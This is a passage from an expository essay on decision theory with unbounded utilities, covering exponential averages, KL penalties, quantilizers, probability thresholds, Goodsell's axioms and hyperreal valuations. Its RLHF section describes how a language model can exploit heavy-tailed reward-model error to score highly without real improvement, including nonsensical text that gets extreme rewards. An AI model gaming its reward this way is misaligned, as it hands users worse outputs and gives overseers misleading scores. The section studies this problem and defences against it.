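The number β plays the same role as the inverse temperature α, except that it can be negative and the average is over the gamble being valued. When β is close to zero, V is close to ordinary expected utility, provided V is finite there. V gives extra weight to good outcomes when β is positive and to bad outcomes when β is negative.

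A positive β makes the divergence worse, because E[exp(βu)] is the partition function with the gamble itself as the reference distribution. The gamble that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2, but its V is 3.09 when β is 0.5 and infinite when β is ln 2 or more. If utility has a heavy upper tail, V is infinite for every positive β.

With a negative β, even the St. Petersburg gamble has a finite value, about 4.35 when β is −0.1. But ranking gambles this way amounts to bounding utility, because it is the same as maximizing the expected value of −exp(βu), which never rises above zero. Apart from a constant, this is the bounded function 1 − exp(−v/k) with k = 1/|β|. With β at −0.01, the gamble is worth 7.0, as it was with k = 100.

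*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the same formula as a worst case for scoring a language model's answers under uncertainty about the scores. As in Christensen's models, an imagined opponent picks the probabilities, here with a penalty of 1/|β| per unit of KL divergence. In the St. Petersburg gamble with β = −0.1, the opponent does best by raising the chance of the smallest prize from 50% to 63% and making the large prizes much rarer. Expected utility is then 3.37, and adding the penalty of 0.98 gives 4.35.

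The bound applies only to gains. If someone loses n with probability proportional to 1/n³, her average loss is 1.37, but V is minus infinity for every negative β. In the Pasadena gamble, V is minus infinity for every negative β and plus infinity for every positive β. V always has a value because exponentials are positive and so can't cancel, but it can't rank Altadena above Pasadena when it is infinite for both.

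Exponential averages have one advantage over functions with both an upper and a lower bound. If two gambles are independent, the V of their sum is the sum of their Vs, so a background that the choice doesn't affect, such as ancient Egypt, drops out of every comparison. The background no longer drops out if its V is infinite. With β = −0.01, a sure gain of 1 has a V of 1, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 has a V of only 0.1. Adding Wilkinson's uncertain past, a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000, gives both options a V of minus infinity, even though the long shot then stochastically dominates the sure gain.

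### A penalty for leaving a reference distribution

Now suppose someone can choose any distribution g over outcomes, but incurs a penalty for departing from a reference distribution q. With β positive, her score is

E_g[u] − KL(g‖q)/β

where E_g[u] is the expected utility under g. In the holiday example, let q give Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let β be 4 ln 2. Staying with q scores 0.725. Going to Cardiff for certain has an expected utility of 1 and a penalty of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. The exponential distribution P, with probabilities of about 0.02, 0.23 and 0.75, scores 0.85, which is the best possible.

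To see why, we can rewrite the score of any g as

(1/β) ln Z − KL(g‖P)/β

The second term reaches its minimum of zero when g is P, so the best score is (1/β) ln Z. Dymetman proves this for every case in which Z is finite. This score is the exponential average of q with a positive β, so it can be infinite even when the mean is finite. If utility has a heavy upper tail under q, Z is infinite for every positive β, and the scores have no upper bound, however severe the penalty.

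For example, suppose that under q the chance of a utility above x is 1/x² for every x of at least 1. The average is 2, and the chance of a utility above 10⁸ is 10⁻¹⁶. Moving a probability of 0.0001 onto those utilities raises expected utility by at least about 10,000. The KL divergence is only

0.0001 × ln(0.0001/10⁻¹⁶) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0027

where the subtracted 0.0001 reflects the slightly lower probability of everything else. Going further into the tail gives a larger gain for a smaller penalty.

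| Utilities above | Chance under q | Probability moved there | Gain in expected utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | At least about 10,000 | 0.0027 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | At least about 1 million | 0.00004 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻³² | 10⁻⁸ | At least about 100 million | 0.0000005 |

The penalty is small because KL divergence depends on logarithms. In the first row, the new probability is 10¹² times the old one, but the logarithm of this ratio is only 27.6, and it is multiplied by a weight of 0.0001. If utilities have an exponential tail and an average of 1, the outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁶ are those with utilities above 36.8. The same shift in probability then has the same KL divergence but raises average utility by only 0.004.

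### Language models and their reward scores

AI developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards while penalizing its KL divergence from the original language model. The penalty is supposed to limit the harm from errors in the reward model.

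Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether it does. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true utility and an error. They prove that if the reward has a finite average and a heavy upper tail under the original model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility has a light tail, the reward can grow without limit while true utility ends up no higher than the original model's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

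With light tails, a limit on KL divergence limits the average reward. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this independence seems to fail in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words and word fragments) and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, though one set of random sequences was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. In the example above, by contrast, a tiny divergence produced an enormous gain.

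These experiments suggest that the theorem didn't describe those reward models, but they provide little evidence about later ones. Another reason for caution about applying the theorem is that a language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards are bounded and a best policy always exists. The practical danger is that this policy may depend on a few extreme scores.

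Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different penalty, Rényi divergence, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Its order-2 version takes the logarithm of the average probability ratio instead of the average of the logarithm. Moving 0.0001 of probability onto an event with a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁶ gives a divergence of about 18.4 instead of 0.0027. They prove that capping this divergence also limits the average reward for many heavy-tailed rewards, but their theorem requires tails that shrink faster than any power law.

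An order-2 limit caps the possible gain only if the square of utility has a finite average under q. With the 1/x² power-law tail above, that average is infinite, so the possible gain is still unlimited, although it grows very slowly further into the tail. An order-3 limit would cap the gain in that example. But no order helps if expected utility is already infinite under q, because staying with q then has an infinite score and no penalty.

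Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy on purpose by raising reward scores to powers of up to 10, which preserves their order. They then judged the resulting answers with a stronger reward model. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed during training with the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. They say that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they also tested attacks in which nonsensical text receives extreme rewards. Heavy tails could therefore appear during training even if they don't appear in ordinary samples.

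Much recent theory avoids the problem by assuming bounded rewards. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and gives an upper bound on how much a system loses while it learns which actions are best. The bound contains the factor exp(2β). If rewards ran from 0 to 10 instead, rescaling them would turn this factor into exp(20β), or about 485 million when β is 1, and the bound would still be finite but no longer very informative.

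Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, do not assume that rewards are bounded. They study a method that draws N answers from the original model and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. These probabilities can always be normalized because the sum has only N terms. They prove that the method never departs further from the original model than the distribution that reweights all possible answers by the same exponential. Their proof requires that distribution to exist and to have a finite KL divergence from the original, so it doesn't cover rewards with heavy upper tails.

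### Drawing from the best fraction

A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution, keeps the best fraction f of the probability, and draws an action from that part. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. With the holiday gamble as the reference distribution and f = 0.6, a quantilizer keeps all of Cardiff's 0.5 and 0.1 of Bangkok's 0.3, so it chooses Cardiff with probability 5/6 and Bangkok with probability 1/6.

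The weights it keeps always total f, so normalizing never fails. Only the order of the utilities matters, so neither a large α nor an enormous utility can make the total diverge.

The method also limits harm that the utility function leaves out. MIRI describes an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If actions drawn from the reference distribution cause a crash with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 causes one with probability at most one in 10,000, because it never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/f. According to a forum comment, *explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best one can do when one knows only a limit on the average true harm under the reference distribution. The comment adds that drawing N actions and taking the best is simpler and almost as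 good.

The limit of 1/f also rules out the strategy that got around the KL penalty. With f = 0.01, an event with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁶ can have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴. In the example with the 1/x² tail, utilities above 10⁸ then add at most 0.000002 to expected utility, compared with at least 10,000 before.

If expected utility is finite under the reference distribution, it therefore stays finite. But if large gains make it infinite, a quantilizer can't change that, because it keeps the whole upper tail. The best quarter of the St. Petersburg gamble consists of prizes of 8, 16, 32 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This is another St. Petersburg gamble, with every prize four times as large. (Unlimited losses are easier to handle, since a quantilizer discards the worst outcomes.)

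A small f can also eliminate the gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues consider someone who, like a quantilizer, chooses at random among outcomes whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose the error in the reward is independent of true utility and has a heavy tail, while true utility has a sufficiently lighter one. As the threshold rises, average true utility returns to its level under the reference distribution, because the highest rewards are almost entirely due to error.

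A quantilizer must also be able to rank actions. If de Blanc's theorem applies to someone, no untried action has a finite expected utility for her, so she may not know which actions belong in the best fraction. If she ranks paying Pascal's mugger highest, her protection depends on how rarely people in the reference distribution pay muggers. When f is 0.01, she pays with probability at most one in 10,000 if they pay one time in a million, but she always pays if they pay one time in a hundred.

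### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest of these repairs is to ignore outcomes that are too unlikely. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it for the St. Petersburg gamble, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen reports two more recent defenders: Bradley Monton, who argues that one ought to ignore very small probabilities, and Nicholas Smith, who argues that one is allowed to.

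In the simplest version, one sets a threshold t, assumes that no outcome with a probability below t will happen, and maximizes expected utility. At most 1/t outcomes can have a probability of t or more, so every expected utility is a finite sum. Kosonen lists three proposed thresholds. The French naturalist Buffon used the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he put at 1 in 10,000. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, used the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37. Monton's threshold is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row. The table shows what each implies.

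| Threshold | St. Petersburg | Alternating St. Petersburg | Pasadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 13 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 17 | −1 | 0.72 |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | 0 | 0.68 |

All three gambles now have finite values, though the alternating gamble's value depends on whether the last toss that counts is odd-numbered or even-numbered. Bostrom's Pascal keeps his wallet, since his credence in the mugger's promise, 10⁻¹⁶, is below all three thresholds. A tiny chance of a St. Petersburg gamble in either city no longer prevents someone from preferring Cardiff to Amsterdam.

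The same cut-off makes any partition function finite, but the result isn't always useful. If outcome n has reference probability 1/2ⁿ and utility n², Buffon's threshold leaves 13 outcomes. With α = 1, the last of these is about 36 billion times as probable as the one before it, so the distribution depends almost entirely on where the cut-off falls.

### What counts as one outcome?

A holiday in Cardiff could go in millions of ways, with different weather, meals and conversations. If each counts as a separate outcome, each may be less likely than 1 in 10,000, in which case the rule would ignore them all. Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by utility, so that two outcomes count as the same if the person is indifferent between them.

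This helps, but a gamble's outcomes can also have many different utilities. If a prize is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20,000, each number has a probability below Buffon's threshold. The person could lower her threshold until some outcomes count. But if a dart lands at random on a board and every point gives a different utility, each outcome has probability zero, so any positive threshold excludes them all. Kosonen notes that one could dismiss such cases as rare in practice.

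Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an overview of the debate, describes a related proposal that needs no threshold. Under "knowledge-based discounting", one first rules out whatever one knows to be false and then maximizes expected utility. Pascal can then ignore the mugger if he knows that the mugger is lying, but it is unclear whether he can know this while also thinking that there is a small chance he is wrong.

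### Cut-offs and dominance

The simplest version of ignoring small probabilities treats a tiny chance of a million dollars as no better than nothing, even though it might turn out better and can't turn out worse. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties avoids this, but Kosonen shows that such a rule can still prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse.

| Option | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
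|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose the threshold is 3% and utility equals dollars. The chance of $100 is 1% in A and 2% in B, so the rule ignores both. A's remaining outcomes average 5/0.99, or about $5.05, and B's average 4.9/0.98, or $5. The rule therefore ranks A above B, although B always pays at least as much, because B improves one of A's outcomes to $100, which is rare enough to ignore.

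One could instead ignore unlikely states of the world, which removes the same states from both options. Kosonen shows that this can produce a cycle. Let a random number from 1 to 100 determine the payoffs, and let the threshold be 2%.

| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is high enough to count, so A is better by 20 to 10. Between B and C, number 1 is a separate state and too unlikely to count, so B is better. Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and neither counts, so C is better. Dividing the states once for all three options removes this cycle and makes B the best. But the person would then choose A over B when only those two are available, and B when C is available too.

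Ignoring improbable states also causes a problem when many people face the same choice. Suppose a million people could each lower the risk of a disaster by one in ten million. If each ignores such a small chance of making a difference, none acts, although together they could lower the risk by ten percentage points.

More promising versions apply the threshold to the whole tail instead of to single outcomes. One version caps utility at the highest level that the person has at least a t chance of reaching. It limits losses in the same way, and ties again go to the option with higher ordinary expected utility. In the dominance example, both options have a 51% chance of at least $10 and less than a 3% chance of anything better, so both are worth 5.1 and the tie-break correctly favours B. With Buffon's threshold, the St. Petersburg gamble is worth 15. Another version removes the same amount of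 probability from each end of the distribution.

These rules give every gamble a finite value, but the tie-break can bring back the original problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of the Pasadena gamble ties with getting nothing, so the tie-break compares their ordinary expected utilities, and the gamble's is undefined. The results may also depend on whether the cap applies to a person's total utility or to changes from the status quo. If the cap applies to total utility and the person already thinks she has a fair chance of going to heaven, a reward as good as heaven lies below the cap, and even a tiny chance that the mugger will provide one counts in full. Capping changes instead avoids this, but Kosonen argues, using Wilkinson's results, that doing so must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

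### The Independence money pump

Capping the tail works like bounding utility, except that the cap depends on the gamble. This dependence violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence condition. Suppose someone with a 2% threshold prefers a sure 0 to a coin flip between gaining 1 and losing a million. If each option is mixed with a 98% chance of gaining 1, the chance of the loss falls to 1%. She then ignores the loss and no longer prefers the option with the sure 0.

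| Mixture | 1% | 1% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With the coin flip | −1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of losing a million is now only 1%, so she ignores it. She values the first mixture at 0.98 and the second at 0.99, and would still prefer the second if the possible loss were a trillion.

Kosonen describes how a trader could exploit her. Suppose she holds the second mixture. A random draw will give her 1 with probability 98%, and the coin flip otherwise. If she gets the coin flip, the trader will offer to exchange it for a sure 0. Before the draw, he offers to cancel this exchange for a fee of 0.005. She knows that she would accept the exchange, so refusing to pay amounts to having the first mixture, worth 0.98. Paying the fee leaves her with the second mixture at a value of about 0.985, so she pays. But she could have kept the second mixture for nothing by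 refusing both offers.

One possible reply is that her rule applies to changes from the status quo, and that the mixture she already holds may count as the status quo. Switching to the other mixture would then bring a 1% chance of gaining a million and a 1% chance of losing 1. She ignores both chances, and the tie-break favours switching, so she doesn't pay the fee. Kosonen points out that this works only if she starts with the second mixture. If the trader offers it to her as something new, the problem returns.

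Smith and Monton answered an earlier objection about repeated choices by proposing to assess similar choices together. Kosonen argues that this doesn't help here, and the example involves only one draw and two offers.

She could also plan to refuse both offers and follow the plan. This saves the fee, but if the draw leaves her with the coin flip, she must keep a 50% chance of losing a million when she could have nothing instead. A defender can say that keeping a good plan sometimes requires choices that would be foolish on their own. Kosonen replies that this choice is unreasonable even as part of a plan, since the loss can be as large as we like and its probability after the draw can be close to 1. The agent would even commit to the coin flip before the draw rather than wait for free information. Kosonen concedes that calling this commitment irrational may beg the question, because it follows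 directly from preferring the second mixture.

A sharp threshold creates a second way to exploit her. With t = 1/10,000, a 1/10,000 chance of gaining a million is worth 100 to her, but a chance smaller by one in a billion is worth nothing except as a tie-break. She would therefore give up 50 to raise the smaller chance to 1/10,000, which adds only 0.001 to ordinary expected utility. The same problem arises whether or not a chance of exactly t counts as negligible.

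People who maximize unbounded expected utility can also be exploited. Like Lin with her St. Petersburg tickets, they may pay to avoid a trade they could refuse. But exploiting Lin requires gambles with infinitely many outcomes, whereas the Independence money pump requires only a coin flip, a random draw and three possible payoffs. Someone who expects to face only finite gambles therefore has more to lose from ignoring small probabilities than from maximizing expected utility.

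## Ranking gambles that have no expected utility

Bounding utility and ignoring small probabilities both change how people should choose between ordinary gambles with a few outcomes. Another approach avoids this by keeping utility unbounded, following expected utility wherever it is finite, and adding rules for the gambles that expected utility can't rank.

### Averaging the differences

The Petrograd gamble pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg gamble however the coin lands, yet both have infinite expected utility. In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed to subtract first and average afterwards. If the gambles pay aₙ and bₙ in state n, which has probability pₙ, the relative expectation of the first over the second is

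p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

The first gamble is better if this sum is positive. For Petrograd and St. Petersburg, every difference is 1, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Altadena beats Pasadena by 1 in the same way.

In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham points out gaps in the formula. It assumes that the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. It gives no answer if Altadena and Pasadena use different coins, because each state is then a pair of results, and the gains and losses across those pairs each have an infinite total. It also can't compare Pasadena with a sure 0, because the differences are then just Pasadena's own payoffs.

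Kenny Easwaran's weak expectations, also from 2008, fill some of these gaps. We calculate a gamble's expected utility while ignoring every payoff beyond ±t, then let t grow without limit. If the result approaches a number, and the chance of a payoff beyond ±t shrinks faster than 1/t, that number is the gamble's weak expectation. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2. Someone who played it many times would very probably average close to ln 2 per game, although rare, enormous payoffs would keep pushing the average away from ln 2 however long they played.

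The Arroyo gamble narrowly fails this test. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/12, and so on, so multiplying each payoff by its probability again gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, and so on. It fails because the chance of a payoff beyond ±t is about 1/t, which is too high. In 2014 Easwaran replaced the condition on the tails with a weaker one, which ensures only that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the gamble's value. Under this condition, the Arroyo gamble also has the value ln 2.

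### Lining up outcomes from worst to best

Difference Minimizing Theory combines Colyvan's subtraction with Easwaran's later method. Meacham matches payoffs by rank instead of by state, so the worst 1% of one gamble goes with the worst 1% of the other, and so on up to the best. Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena at every rank, even if the two games use different coins. If the differences still include infinite gains and losses, Meacham ignores differences beyond ±t and lets t grow.

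Because the theory respects stochastic dominance, it has the odd consequence that a fair bet can be worth refusing. Suppose someone with a St. Petersburg ticket can toss another coin to double her prize or lose it. After the extra toss, she gets 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The only change is that a half chance of 2 has become a half chance of 0, so she should refuse the bet. She should also refuse the reverse bet, which doubles the prize when the first bet loses it. Yet averaging the payoffs of the two bets in each state gives back the original ticket, so the average of two gambles can be better than either of them.

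Meacham accepts this, because otherwise something other than probabilities and utilities would determine what a person should choose. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's tickets pose a harder challenge. X and Y each have the same probability of each payoff as the St. Petersburg ticket Z, but together they always pay 2 more than twice what Z pays. Swapping Z for X gains Z if the additional coin lands heads and 2 − Z if it lands tails. Meacham's theory doesn't rank this swap against doing nothing. Adding one unit to every payoff makes the swap clearly better, but the theory still doesn't rank it against doing nothing. So two options aren't necessarily equally good when neither is better, and Meacham rejects the proof because the proof depends on that inference.

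### Goodsell's axioms

Goodsell thinks that proposals like these are plausibly true but too complicated to be basic assumptions, and looks for simpler axioms that imply them. The system starts with the following:

- The ranking of gambles is complete and transitive.
- It satisfies Independence.
- Expected utility ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes, and every real number is the utility of some outcome.
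- A gamble that stochastically dominates another is better.

The axioms omit von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity, which would make every gamble exactly as good as some outcome. They cannot include it, because stochastic dominance makes the St. Petersburg gamble better than every outcome.

Goodsell adds two symmetry principles to these axioms. Under the first, two gambles keep their order if every outcome of both improves by the same amount, or if every outcome's distance from some fixed outcome is multiplied by the same positive factor. So someone who prefers Pasadena to a sure 0.5 must prefer a doubled Pasadena to a sure 1. Under the second, the order reverses if every gain becomes an equal loss and vice versa.

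The symmetry principles go further than the familiar point that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. Changing the zero or unit only relabels the same outcomes, like switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The principles are about replacing the outcomes with different ones, which is more like heating the room. Wherever expected utility exists, it satisfies the principles automatically. Elsewhere they are new assumptions, which Goodsell proves don't follow from the other axioms.

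They determine the value of the alternating St. Petersburg gamble, which pays (−2)ⁿ. Call it A. Half the time it pays −2. Otherwise it pays 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is A again with every payoff multiplied by −2. So

A = ½(−2) + ½(−2A)

Suppose A is better than a sure −1/2. By symmetry, −2A is worse than a sure 1. By Independence, A is then worse than an even chance of −2 and 1, which is worth −1/2, and this contradicts the supposition. Supposing that A is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. Since the ranking is complete, A is worth exactly −1/2. (The ordinary St. Petersburg gamble would have to satisfy x = 1 + x, which no real number does.)

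Pasadena also needs a continuity axiom, under which a ranking can't suddenly change in the limit when the expected difference between gambles shrinks to zero. Enlarge Pasadena's losses so that the payoffs become 2, −4, 8/3, −16/3, 32/5, −64/5 and so on. This has an expected cost of

1/(1×2) + 1/(3×4) + 1/(5×6) + … = ln 2

In the new gamble, every gain is paired with a loss that is twice as large and half as likely. Goodsell proves that these pairs cancel, because each payoff's contribution to the sum shrinks towards zero. The new gamble is therefore worth 0, and Pasadena is worth ln 2. Such pairs don't always cancel, as the alternating gamble shows. The same axioms imply Colyvan's rule.

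The table compares the proposals. In the mirrored St. Petersburg gamble, an extra coin toss determines whether the player wins or loses the usual prize.

| Choice | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Difference Minimizing Theory | Goodsell's axioms with symmetry and continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd or St. Petersburg, same coin | Petrograd by 1 | No verdict | Petrograd by 1 | Petrograd by 1 |
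| Altadena or Pasadena, different coins | No verdict | Altadena by 1 | Altadena by 1 | Altadena by 1 |
| Pasadena or a sure 0 | No verdict | Pasadena by ln 2 | Pasadena by ln 2 | Pasadena by ln 2 |
| Arroyo or a sure 0 | No verdict | No verdict | Arroyo by ln 2 | Arroyo by ln 2 |
| Alternating St. Petersburg or a sure 0 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Sure 0 by 1/2 |
| Mirrored St. Petersburg or a sure 0 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Equally good |

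Symmetry also implies a value for swapping Z for X, which Meacham leaves unranked. The swap's two possible results, Z and 2 − Z, are equally far above and below 1, so it is worth 1. Swapping another Z for Y is also worth 1, and the two swaps together give the guaranteed gain of 2. But X and Z offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so they are equally good when owned alone. Someone can therefore make a swap worth 1 and end up with a ticket no better than the one she gave up.

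Goodsell proves the whole system consistent. The proof starts from a partial ranking based on expected utilities cut off at ±t, and shows that one can always settle another open comparison without breaking the rules. A consequence of the axiom of choice then guarantees that a complete ranking exists, although, as with infinite utility streams, nobody can write one down.

Completeness is also the weakest step in the derivation of −1/2. Without it, the argument shows only that A is neither better nor worse than −1/2. Meacham could accept that and still leave A unranked.

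### Infinite numbers as values

One can also give divergent sums infinite values. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses the hyperreal numbers, which can be built from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for 5, and 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number called ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …. Ord defines an infinite sum as the sequence of its running totals, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.

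To value a gamble, Ord goes through the possible utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding each one's contribution to expected utility. The St. Petersburg gamble contributes 1 at each of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so its running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, .... These totals represent the infinite number L, the whole part of log₂ ω, which is smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Doubling every prize gives 2L − 2, so the doubled gamble is better than the original, as it should be. A half chance of the doubled gamble is worth L − 1, which matches Meacham's verdict on double or nothing.

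The method can also total the welfare of infinite populations. If every generation has a welfare of 1, the total is ω. If one of those generations falls to 0, the total is ω − 1, and if every generation has 2, it is 2ω. Helping one person therefore makes an infinite world better, which removes Bostrom's paralysis. For people spread through space, Ord adds up welfare in a growing sphere or cube, so an even density of ρ gives a total proportional to ρω³. But this requires a starting point, and no point is physically privileged. Ord also doesn't see how to apply the method to a set of people without locations.

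Some answers depend on which sets of positions count as "large", the same arbitrary choice that affects Lauwers's ranking of utility streams. Two sequences count as the same hyperreal number if they agree at a large set of positions, and a consistent choice of large sets is called an ultrafilter. If we add up the alternating gamble toss by toss, the running totals are −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, so its value is −1 if the set of odd positions is large and 0 if the set of even positions is. Ord suggests averaging over ultrafilters, and an even split between these two values would give Goodsell's −1/2, but Ord has not found a suitable definition of the average.

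Even Petrograd's advantage depends on this choice. A running total that stops at utility 8 includes the St. Petersburg prize of 8 but excludes the matching Petrograd prize of 9. If the powers of two form a large set of positions, Petrograd is infinitesimally worse than St. Petersburg, although its prize is always one unit larger. Otherwise, Petrograd is better by almost exactly 1.

Ord responds to this dependence by accepting only claims that hold for every ultrafilter. For utility streams, this gives exactly the overtaking criterion. Ord also proposes adding up payoffs by rank from worst to best, as Meacham does. That seems the better repair, because the sums for both gambles would then stop at the same rank and Petrograd would always come out better.

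### A value without a price

Ord grants that Russell and Isaacs's argument against an infinite fair price for the St. Petersburg gamble applies to L. His method also gives outcomes values similar to L, which counts against the reply that gambles can be worth L but outcomes can't. For example, a future with a welfare of 1 only in generations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is worth the whole part of √ω. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible results.

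Pedersen and Alexander (2025) call preferences coherent if no finite combination of trades leads to a sure loss or to certain other conflicts. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, they prove that any coherent preferences, even over unbounded gambles, extend to a complete ranking of all gambles, and that if this ranking is coherent, numbers from some extension of the real line can represent it.

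This doesn't contradict Russell and Isaacs. In Pedersen and Alexander's theory, all payoffs are ordinary real numbers, and only gambles get infinite values. An infinite value represents a gamble's place in the ranking, and no outcome has to have that value. The values also add up across gambles, so X and Y together must be worth 2 more than two Z tickets. At least one of X and Y is then worth more than Z, which Goodsell and Meacham rule out because the probabilities are the same.

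### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney has proposed a much weaker requirement, that an agent never choose a gamble if another available one stochastically dominates it. By itself, this rule leaves most pairs of gambles unranked. For example, it doesn't rank a coin flip between 0 and 3 against a sure 1, because the flip is more likely to give at least 2 but less likely to give at least 1.

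Uncertainty about the rest of the world can determine which option to choose. Someone who cares about the world's total value is uncertain about most of it, and her choice only adds to this background value. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10. The total then has an 84.0% chance of exceeding −10 with the coin flip and an 83.4% chance with the sure 1. The coin flip also gives a higher chance of exceeding every other level, so she must choose it, as expected utility recommends. The same is true for any scale above about 2.1.

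This requires the background's tails to be heavy enough. If the background is normally distributed, the coin flip never dominates, however wide the distribution. Far into the lower tail, probability falls so steeply that one guaranteed unit reduces the chance of a terrible total more than a half chance of three units does.

With a Laplace background of scale s, a gamble dominates a sure amount exactly when the amount is no more than the gamble's exponential average with β = −1/s. If s is 1,000, she must prefer the St. Petersburg gamble to any sure amount up to 10.1, which is also the limit under the bounded function with k = 1,000. If the sure amount is larger, she may choose either option, whereas under the bounded function she must choose the sure amount.

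By the same formula, an agent has to give up one happy day for a long shot only if its chance of success is at least about 1/s. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, so he may keep his wallet unless s is about 10¹⁶ days or more. The Pasadena game neither dominates nor is dominated by any sure amount against this background.

Awkwardly, the obligation arises from her ignorance about irrelevant matters. If she learned the exact value of the rest of the world, whatever it was, neither the coin flip nor the sure 1 would dominate, and she could choose either. Research into the ancient Indus Valley could thus remove the requirement without providing any information about her options. This problem is milder than Wilkinson's Indology objection, because the research never makes the coin flip wrong.

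### Fanaticism and countable principles

The theories of Colyvan, Meacham, Goodsell and Ord all agree with expected utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes. If utility is unbounded, they are therefore fanatical, and Pascal should still hand over his wallet for a large enough promise when the promise is the only thing at stake. In Ord's theory, the same is true of infinite goods. A one-in-a-googol chance of an eternity worth ω is better than a St. Petersburg ticket, because L is smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Ord suspects the answer is that morality can demand only so much, so that it would be better to pay the mugger but permissible not to.

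These theories also offer little help when every option involves infinitely many remote possibilities. If de Blanc's theorem applies to both paying and refusing, the positive and negative differences between them can each have an infinite total, in which case Colyvan's rule doesn't rank them. Goodsell's completeness axiom implies that one option is better or that they are equally good, but the axioms may not determine which of these is true.

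The Countable Sure Thing Principle cannot be satisfied here either. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, shows that a complete ranking satisfies the corresponding version of Independence for infinite mixtures if and only if it can be represented by lists of bounded utilities, where later entries matter only if all earlier ones are equal, as in alphabetical order. On such a ranking, some goods can be infinitely better than others, as the aquarium is for Maggie, so dropping Continuity does allow for heaven. But finite utilities still cannot grow without limit, as the St. Petersburg gamble requires.

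Requiring only stochastic dominance avoids a direct conflict by permitting more choices. In the earlier example, Lin travelled to Long Beach to swap ticket A for ticket B and $100. After she learns that B pays $16, the rule permits her to accept the $116, since ticket A doesn't dominate that sum unless her background uncertainty has a scale of more than about 10³⁵ dollars. She can then carry out her plan and make a profit on the trip. But the rule also permits her to keep A, which would leave her $50 poorer than if she had stayed at home.
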